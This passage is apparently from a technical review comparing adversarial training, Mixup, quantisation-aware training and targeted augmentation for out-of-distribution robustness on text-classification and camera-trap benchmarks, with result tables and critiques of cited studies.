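To test this, the team could replace the same number of words with random synonyms from WordNet and train a second network on the result. If the second network did as well as the first on the shifted reviews, the new words would explain the gain. If it did worse, choosing the most harmful synonyms would matter too.

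The team could also test this explanation by counting the words in each shifted review that are missing from the original training set but present among the substitutes. Accuracy should rise most on reviews with many such words. Training with FreeLB would be a further check because it adds no new words, so an equal gain would count against the explanation.

The gain also needs confirmation, because even if adversarial training made no difference, the adversarially trained model would score higher on both test sets about a quarter of the time.

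### Word replacement with pretrained models

Yoo and Qi tested word replacement on BERT and RoBERTa, with three training runs for each result. They trained models on 20,000 IMDb reviews, 30,000 Yelp reviews or 8,500 short film reviews from the MR dataset, and tested each model on reviews from another source. They also trained models on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied text.

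Their attack, A2T, is faster than earlier ones because it ranks all the words in a text with a single gradient calculation. It replaces the top-ranked words one at a time with close synonyms. Each synonym must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text must remain similar in meaning, as measured by a small language model. A2T took about 6 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 17 for TextFooler, a widely used attack. Before each of three passes through the data, the program added altered texts equal to 20% of the training set.

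A variant, A2T-MLM, gets its substitute words from a language model that predicts which words fit the gap. Yoo and Qi also tried two ways of adding training text without an attack. SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill them in, and back-translation translates a text into German and back. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Network, training and test data | Standard | A2T | A2T-MLM | SSMBA | Back-translation |
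|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb to Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | 91.59 | 91.73 |
| BERT, MR to Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | 89.49 | 89.46 |
| BERT, Yelp to IMDb | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | 88.54 | 88.77 |
| BERT, SNLI to MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | 73.27 | 72.82 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb to Yelp | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 | 94.11 | 93.84 |
| RoBERTa, MR to Yelp | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 | 93.03 | 93.77 |
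| RoBERTa, Yelp to IMDb | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 | 91.90 | 91.76 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI to MNLI | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 | 77.02 | 76.70 |
| Mean | 87.69 | 87.70 | 85.58 | 87.37 | 87.36 |

A2T beat standard training in six of eight cases, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can improve accuracy across domains. But the average gain is only 0.01 points, because one loss of 2.15 points cancels the small gains. That loss came from training on MR, the smallest training set and the closest in size to Hu and colleagues' 5,000 reviews.

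Both studies tested the shift from IMDb to Yelp, where A2T raised accuracy by 0.37 points for BERT and 0.32 for RoBERTa. It also raised accuracy on IMDb itself, by 0.52 and 0.31 points, so the gains on Yelp don't suggest that A2T helps specifically with the shift.

A2T-MLM also adds new words, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases, by 2.1 points on average. Yoo and Qi suggest that its substitutes often change the meaning of a text. In "the film was good", for example, it could replace "good" with "bad" as easily as with "fine", and the altered review would keep the label "favourable". New words therefore help only if the label still fits, which is also a concern for PWWS.

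SSMBA and back-translation also bring in new words, and each beat standard training in only two of eight cases. A2T did better than each of them in six of the eight. This suggests that choosing harmful synonyms has some value, but neither SSMBA nor back-translation is a clean control, because both can change much more than single words.

### Results on a wider range of shifts

In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of adversarial training on a large RoBERTa model. For sentiment, they trained on SST-2 (67,000 short texts from film reviews) and averaged accuracy over five other sources: Yelp, Amazon, IMDb, IMDb reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and lines of poetry. For entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they trained on MNLI and tested on seven other datasets. Accuracies are in percent.

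| Training | Sentiment, ID | Sentiment, OOD | Entailment, ID | Entailment, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.29 | 91.79 | 89.97 | 64.31 |
| One-step embedding attack | 96.48 | 91.75 | 90.24 | 64.23 |
| FreeLB | 96.33 | 91.94 | 90.27 | 64.94 |
| SMART | 96.86 | 91.49 | 90.74 | 63.27 |
| RIFT | 96.41 | 89.55 | 89.73 | 62.33 |
| Word replacement (VAT-D) | 95.83 | 90.86 | – | – |
| Weight consolidation | 96.60 | 92.15 | 90.54 | 65.04 |

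SMART combines an embedding attack with a penalty on abrupt changes in the network's predictions during training. RIFT is an adversarial method designed to preserve the features the network learned in pretraining. FreeLB was the only adversarial method that raised OOD accuracy on both tasks, and its gain of 0.15 points on sentiment is smaller than the variation between runs. Word replacement lowered OOD accuracy on sentiment by 0.93 points, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found with their small network.

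The training did make the model more robust to attacks. On texts written or altered to fool sentiment classifiers, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1% with FreeLB and 70.4% with word replacement. As with photographs, this did not make the model much more robust to data from a new source.

Weight consolidation, which uses no attack but penalises the network for moving away from its pretrained weights, gave the highest OOD accuracy in the table on both tasks. *SAFT* (2024) also reports that updating only some of the weights gives higher OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on five language tasks. As with QAT and CLIP, these methods may help because ordinary fine-tuning overwrites useful general knowledge.

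FreeLB did somewhat better in a broader comparison by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They chose one training set and three shifted test sets for each of five tasks, preferring shifts that caused large losses. The table shows FreeLB's change from standard fine-tuning, in accuracy points for the first three tasks and F1 points for the last two.

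| Task | Changes on the three shifted test sets | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | hard sentences +0.6, tweets −2.0, film reviews +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | attacked comments +6.1, tweets −1.6, machine-written texts −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Entailment | adversarial examples −0.1, contracts +3.9, machine-written examples +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Finding names | news −2.4, legal texts +2.8, social media +2.3 | +0.9 |
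| Answering questions | adversarial questions −0.1, news +1.3, search results +2.1 | +1.1 |

FreeLB did better than standard fine-tuning on 9 of 15 test sets, with a mean gain of 0.9 points. Its largest gain was on comments that an automated attack had altered with typos and distracting sentences, so that gain may reflect robustness to attacks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods they tried significantly improves on standard fine-tuning.

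The baseline is uncertain, though, because their preprint gives two accuracies for standard training on the attacked comments, 57.5% and 50.7%. It also describes the sentiment model as the base size of T5, a pretrained language model, but the accuracies match those it reports for the large size. If they ran FreeLB on the smaller model, the comparison understates its benefit.

EDA, another of the five methods, is similar to the random-synonym control. It replaces random words with synonyms, but also inserts, swaps and deletes words. EDA changed accuracy by −1.0, −1.9 and +0.7 points on the three sentiment shifts, so FreeLB did better on two of the three without adding any words. New vocabulary seems to help a pretrained model little, because pretraining already covers most common words, but it could still have helped Hu and colleagues' LSTM.

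Another drawback of FreeLB is the extra computation it needs. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that judges logical arguments, where FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a loss that rewards consistent predictions and needs less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

### How different the shifted reviews are

Yuan and colleagues argue that many popular test sets for text are too similar to the training data. Their model, trained on Amazon reviews, had an accuracy of 90.9% on Amazon, 89.3% on Yelp and 92.7% on IMDb. The IMDb figure is inflated because that dataset has no neutral reviews, but the drop on Yelp is only 1.6 points. Yoo and Qi's BERT model also lost less than 2 points from IMDb to Yelp. A training method has little room to improve on these results, but a small LSTM that misclassifies one in six reviews from the source it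 was trained on may have more room for improvement.

On harder shifts, the choice of model affected accuracy much more than the training method did. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, scored 77.2% on the hard sentences and 65.3% on tweets. The fine-tuned T5 model scored 47.4% and 49.9%. The two models were about equally accurate on film reviews, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 3 points less accurate on Amazon reviews.

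Yuan and colleagues caution that such a model's pretraining data may have included the test data. They consider a shift in time the only kind of shift that is certain for these models, since text published after a model's training data ends must be new to it. None of the comparisons of adversarial training described here includes a test on such text.

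## Camera-trap images: where Mixup helps, and why

In the study by Hu and colleagues, adversarial training helped on shifted reviews but not on photographs from new camera traps, where only Mixup beat standard training. That result comes from one network and one test set. Other experiments on wildlife photographs found either a loss or a gain, and the gain depended on a single camera site.

### Fixed cameras and rare species

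A camera trap stays in one place, so all its photographs have nearly the same background. The iWildCam training photographs come from 243 cameras (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023, *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*). If one camera faces a fallen log and mostly photographs deer, a network can learn to associate the log with deer. This association helps it identify deer in new photographs from the same camera, but not in photographs from other cameras.

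Other parts of the background are useful everywhere. Some iWildCam cameras stand in Kenyan savanna and others in Guatemalan forest. Wild elephants do not live in Guatemala, so the habitat helps to identify an animal, especially one that is blurred or partly hidden. Ideally, a network would ignore the log but still use the habitat.

The mix of species also changes from camera to camera. A camera at a waterhole may photograph mostly zebras even if zebras were uncommon in the training set. iWildCam has 182 classes, many of them rare, and the training images of a rare species may come from only one or two cameras.

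Terra Incognita is a smaller benchmark whose domains are four camera-trap sites, named L38, L43, L46 and L100.

### Accuracy and macro F1

With so many rare species, the choice of score can decide which method looks better. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy, while Gao and colleagues measured macro F1. The F1 score for one species is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a given species, TP counts the animals the network identifies correctly, FP counts the other animals it mistakes for that species, and FN counts the animals of that species it misses. Macro F1 averages F1 over all species, so a species with 50 photographs has the same weight as one with 900.

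In this invented example, the test set contains 900 deer, 50 foxes and 50 ocelots. When a network mislabels deer, it labels half of them as foxes and half as ocelots. When it mislabels foxes or ocelots, it always labels them as deer. The last five rows are percentages.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Deer identified | 810 | 890 |
| Foxes identified | 40 | 15 |
| Ocelots identified | 40 | 15 |
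| Accuracy | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| F1, deer | 93.6 | 95.7 |
| F1, foxes | 59.3 | 42.9 |
| F1, ocelots | 59.3 | 42.9 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7 | 60.5 |

Network B predicts "deer" more often than A. Its accuracy is 3 points higher, but its macro F1 is 10 points lower. A park that counts deer might prefer B, but an ocelot survey would miss 35 of the 50 animals with B, compared with 10 with A.

Published results for Mixup on iWildCam differ in the same way. Hu and colleagues found higher accuracy on new cameras, while Gao and colleagues found that macro F1 fell from 30.2% to 28.9%, a drop of about three times its standard error over five runs. Both teams used a ResNet-50, and both results could be correct.

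Random pairing might cause such a pattern. If deer make up 40% of the photographs, a deer photograph is paired with another deer photograph 40% of the time, and the label stays purely "deer". A species that appears in one photograph in 1,000 is almost always paired with a different species, so its label is mixed. The network may therefore become less confident about rare species than about common ones. The effect could be small, because most blends at α = 0.2 are slight. Reporting both scores for the same trained networks would show whether it occurs.

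The teams' training also differed in other ways. For example, Gao and colleagues tuned α and the share of photographs to blend, and chose among networks using photographs from a separate set of unfamiliar cameras. These differences, rather than the score, may explain why the results differ.

### Mixup at four camera sites

Mixup also appeared to help on Terra Incognita when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under the same conditions for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their version of Mixup blends images from different domains, so on Terra Incognita it combines photographs from two sites.

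They chose each method's settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain in turn when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on images from the test domain. A developer could not normally use test-domain images, but using them here shows how much the choice of settings matters. The table shows the difference in OOD accuracy between Mixup and standard training, in percentage points.

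| Dataset | Training-domain images | Left-out training domain | Test-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | −1.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| VLCS | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| OfficeHome | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Terra Incognita | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| DomainNet | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Mean | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Mixup helped on VLCS and OfficeHome and hurt on DomainNet under all three rules. On Terra Incognita, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.9% under the first rule, but the gain almost vanished under the other two.

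The gain under the first rule also comes from a single site. Mixup raised accuracy from 50.8% to 60.6% at L100 and from 57.9% to 58.5% at L43, but lowered it from 42.5% to 41.1% at L38 and from 37.6% to 35.2% at L46. Without L100, Mixup's average accuracy would be about 1 point below standard training's.

Unstable training may explain the large difference at L100. Javed and colleagues found that accuracy there fluctuated widely during standard training, even when accuracy on the training sites was steady. Scores on the training sites are then a poor guide to which network will do well at L100, so the result depends more on luck. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test-site images to choose settings, standard training's accuracy on Terra Incognita rose by 5.5 points, about three times Mixup's apparent gain.

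Javed and colleagues list the baseline for these comparisons, standard training, at 46.2% on Terra Incognita and 84.7% on PACS, each exactly one point below the figure that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report. These are probably copying errors, because the other three accuracies, all five standard errors and the mean of 63.8% are the same in both papers. Using the original figures reduces QAT's gain on PACS from 3.1 to 2.1 points and its mean gain over the five datasets from 2.8 to 2.4.

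### QAT and adversarial training on the same kind of data

QAT reached 50.8% on Terra Incognita, 3.6 points above the corrected baseline and 1.9 above Mixup. Javed and colleagues report gains there of 2.5 points at 8 bits, 4.0 at 7, 2.3 at 6 and 1.6 at 5, so the benefit depends less on one particular bit-width than it did on PACS.

Accuracy at L100 and L46 became much steadier once rounding began. Part of QAT's gain may therefore come from making it less risky to choose a network by its accuracy on familiar sites. Weight averaging could have a similar effect, and SWAD, which averages weights without rounding, reached 50.0%.

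QAT did not raise accuracy on new cameras in Hu and colleagues' iWildCam experiment. The two studies used different QAT software and different photographs, so it's unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Adversarial training has even less support. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 500 models on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW, a set of satellite photographs labelled by land use. Their adversarial training used ten attack steps per batch, which made training take about ten times as long.

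The score for robustness to shift is accuracy on shifted images divided by ID accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and one set of mild synthetic corruptions. On iWildCam, adversarial training lowered the score in the worst case, and it had no consistent effect on the other two datasets. It also slightly reduced ID accuracy but made the networks much more resistant to attacks.

The "worst case" here is the worst of several networks with randomly chosen settings, so careful tuning might avoid the loss. Corso and colleagues acknowledge this limit and focus on each method's best networks. The best networks trained with AugMix or RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image alterations, improved on every measure in the study, including robustness to shift.

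### Blending photographs or pasting animals

A network that relies on backgrounds can still do well on Mixup's training images. Suppose the camera facing the log photographs only deer, and another, facing a rock, photographs only foxes. A 70:30 blend of their photos shows the log at 70% strength and the rock at 30%, and its label is 70% deer and 30% fox. The network could predict this label exactly from the log and the rock alone.

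Gao and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, cutting animals out of their photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other training cameras. A deer photographed beside a log might then appear beside a stream or a fence, so the model can no longer rely on the log to identify it. They took backgrounds only from cameras that had also photographed the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat.

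They made similar changes for two other datasets. For tissue images from Camelyon17, they varied the stain colours, which differ between hospitals. For bird recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the signal levels. The table gives accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the others, all in percent. Selective Mixup blends only images or recordings of the same class.

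| Training | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, new hospital | Birds, new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| Selective Mixup | 45.4 | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| Targeted changes | 50.2 | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Pasting animals onto backgrounds from plausible habitats raised macro F1 on new cameras by 6.3 points. Using backgrounds from any training camera raised it by 4.5 points, so keeping the habitat plausible added 1.8 points. Pasting also gave positive effective robustness, meaning that out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rose more than in-distribution (ID) scores would predict. General-purpose alterations such as RandAugment raised OOD scores only about as much as predicted.

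Mixup's gain on Camelyon17 is only slightly larger than its standard error. On bird recordings, where blending makes physical sense, Mixup raised macro F1 from 70.0% to 74.0% for familiar microphones but did not improve it for new ones.

Pasting also has an advantage unrelated to its design, because it uses outlines that show where each animal is. Mixup doesn't need outlines, but a developer who wanted to use pasting and had none would have to produce them first, and a poor outline could cut off part of the animal or include some of the old background.

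Gao and colleagues explain the advantage of targeted changes with a linear model. Its background features have a variance of τ² between cameras, which is γ² times their variance within one camera. Let β stand for the weights that link habitat to the correct answer. A model that ignores the background entirely has an average error above the best possible of

E = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

With standard training on D cameras and p background features, where D is smaller than p, the average excess error is at least

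E · (1 − D/p)

This holds even with unlimited photographs from each camera. In the team's simulations, 5 background features describe the habitat and 500 are irrelevant, so p is 505. With 243 cameras, as in iWildCam, the excess error would be at least 52% of E. Adding cameras could lower this minimum.

Targeted changes randomise the 500 irrelevant features, so the model has only 5 background features to learn. With enough cameras, its excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D. The analysis also covers alterations such as horizontal flips, which do not change camera-specific features and do not improve the limit. It does not cover Mixup, which blends both backgrounds and labels.

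### Choosing which photographs to blend

Selective Mixup is meant to break the link between background and species without using outlines. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version called LISA, which uses two kinds of pair. One kind combines images of the same class from different domains, such as a deer by the log and a deer by a stream, so the log fades but the label is still "deer". The other combines images of different classes from the same domain, such as a deer and a fox by the log, so the label changes while the background still shows the log.

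A setting determines how often the program uses each kind of pair. For shifts to new domains, Yao and colleagues used only same-class pairs. Their comparison includes RxRx1 (microscope images of cells in 1,139 classes) and MetaShift (photographs of objects against different backgrounds). The scores, in percent, are average accuracy over images for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, accuracy on the worst group for FMoW and MetaShift, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile for Amazon.

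| Dataset | Standard | Ordinary Mixup | Selective Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| MetaShift | 52.1 | 51.3 | 54.2 |

Selective Mixup did better than standard training on all five datasets, while ordinary Mixup did so on only two. Ordinary Mixup's biggest loss was on RxRx1, where a random partner rarely belongs to the same class. On some image datasets, blending could be replaced with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, but ordinary and selective Mixup always used the same technique on a given dataset.

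On iWildCam, however, selective Mixup scored 0.6 points below standard training. Blending may do more harm there because it fades the animals as well as the backgrounds. In an even blend of two deer photographs, both deer are half transparent, and a small or blurred one may disappear, whereas pasting leaves the animal fully opaque.

### Gains from resampling

Selective Mixup can also change how often each class appears in training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) shows that this change alone can produce much of the method's benefit. For a training set of 90 deer and 10 fox photographs, each given one partner, the table shows the expected number of times each species appears.

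| | Deer | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 90 | 10 |
| Partners of the other species | 10 | 90 |
| Total with these partners | 100 | 100 |
| Partners chosen at random | 90 | 10 |
| Total with random partners | 180 | 20 |

When partners must come from the other species, each of the 90 deer photographs is paired with a fox, so each fox photograph appears about nine times as a partner. The two species end up equally common, as if the developer had balanced the data. With more than two classes, the frequencies become more even but not necessarily equal; shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, for example, become about 49%, 38% and 13%.

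Pairing images at random leaves the shares at 90% and 10%, so resampling can't explain any gain from ordinary Mixup, including the one that Hu and colleagues found on iWildCam. Pairing images from different camera sites, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, could change the mix of species if it gave small sites more weight, but not if standard training already drew equally from every site.

Teney and colleagues separated the two effects by choosing pairs in the usual way but training on the photographs unblended. They dropped half the images at random to keep the batch size the same. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective Mixup did no better than ordinary resampling. On online comments labelled toxic or harmless, the best way of choosing pairs worked even better without blending.

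Yao and colleagues' own results on Waterbirds are consistent with this. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 63.7% with standard training, 56.2% with ordinary Mixup, and 89.2% with LISA. Giving more weight to the rare combinations, without any blending, raised it to 88.0%.

Blending did help on some datasets. Teney and colleagues found a clear gain on yearbook portraits from different periods when they blended pairs from the same class, which does not change the class frequencies. Ordinary Mixup helped in predicting a research preprint's subject from its title, and choosing the pairs selectively added a further gain through resampling.

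Resampling helps when the test data are more balanced than the training data. In a set of hospital records, the larger class fell from 78% of the training data to 67% of the later test data, and balancing the classes improved the results. For the preprint titles, whose test set was still far from balanced, giving all 172 subjects equal weight made the results much worse. Teney and colleagues also swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, and the methods that had previously improved the results then made them worse.

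If a new camera photographs mostly one species, balancing the classes could therefore look harmful when measured by accuracy, but it would look better by macro F1. Training with balanced classes and no blending would be an easy comparison for any claim that selective Mixup helps on camera-trap images.

Resampling cannot explain all of LISA's gains either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in data sources, says that same-class pairs balance the classes, but pairing examples of the same class leaves the class frequencies unchanged. Yao and colleagues used same-class pairs and ignored the domains on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1. Their gains on FMoW and RxRx1 must therefore have another cause, probably the blending itself. The 6.8-point gain on Camelyon17 is less certain because it is only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

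### Larger pretrained models

Changing the pretrained model made a bigger difference than any of these methods. On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues found that a large CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning reached a macro F1 of 43.5% on new cameras, 13.3 points above the smaller ResNet-50. Pasting animals onto other backgrounds added 2 points, bringing the CLIP model to 45.5%, but this was only about a third of the gain it gave the ResNet-50.

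Javed and colleagues' 2025 results on Terra Incognita are similar. A CLIP model reached 60.9% with standard training, 13.7 points above the corrected ResNet-50 baseline. QAT raised the CLIP model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.6 points for the ResNet-50. CLIPood, which scored slightly higher than QAT on DomainNet and OfficeHome, reached 60.5%, slightly below standard training.

Corso and colleagues also found that pretraining substantially improved robustness to shift on iWildCam, even when it used only labelled ImageNet photographs. The most reliable gains came from models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. None of these experiments applied Mixup to a large pretrained model, so they don't show whether Mixup would improve robustness further for a developer who starts from one.
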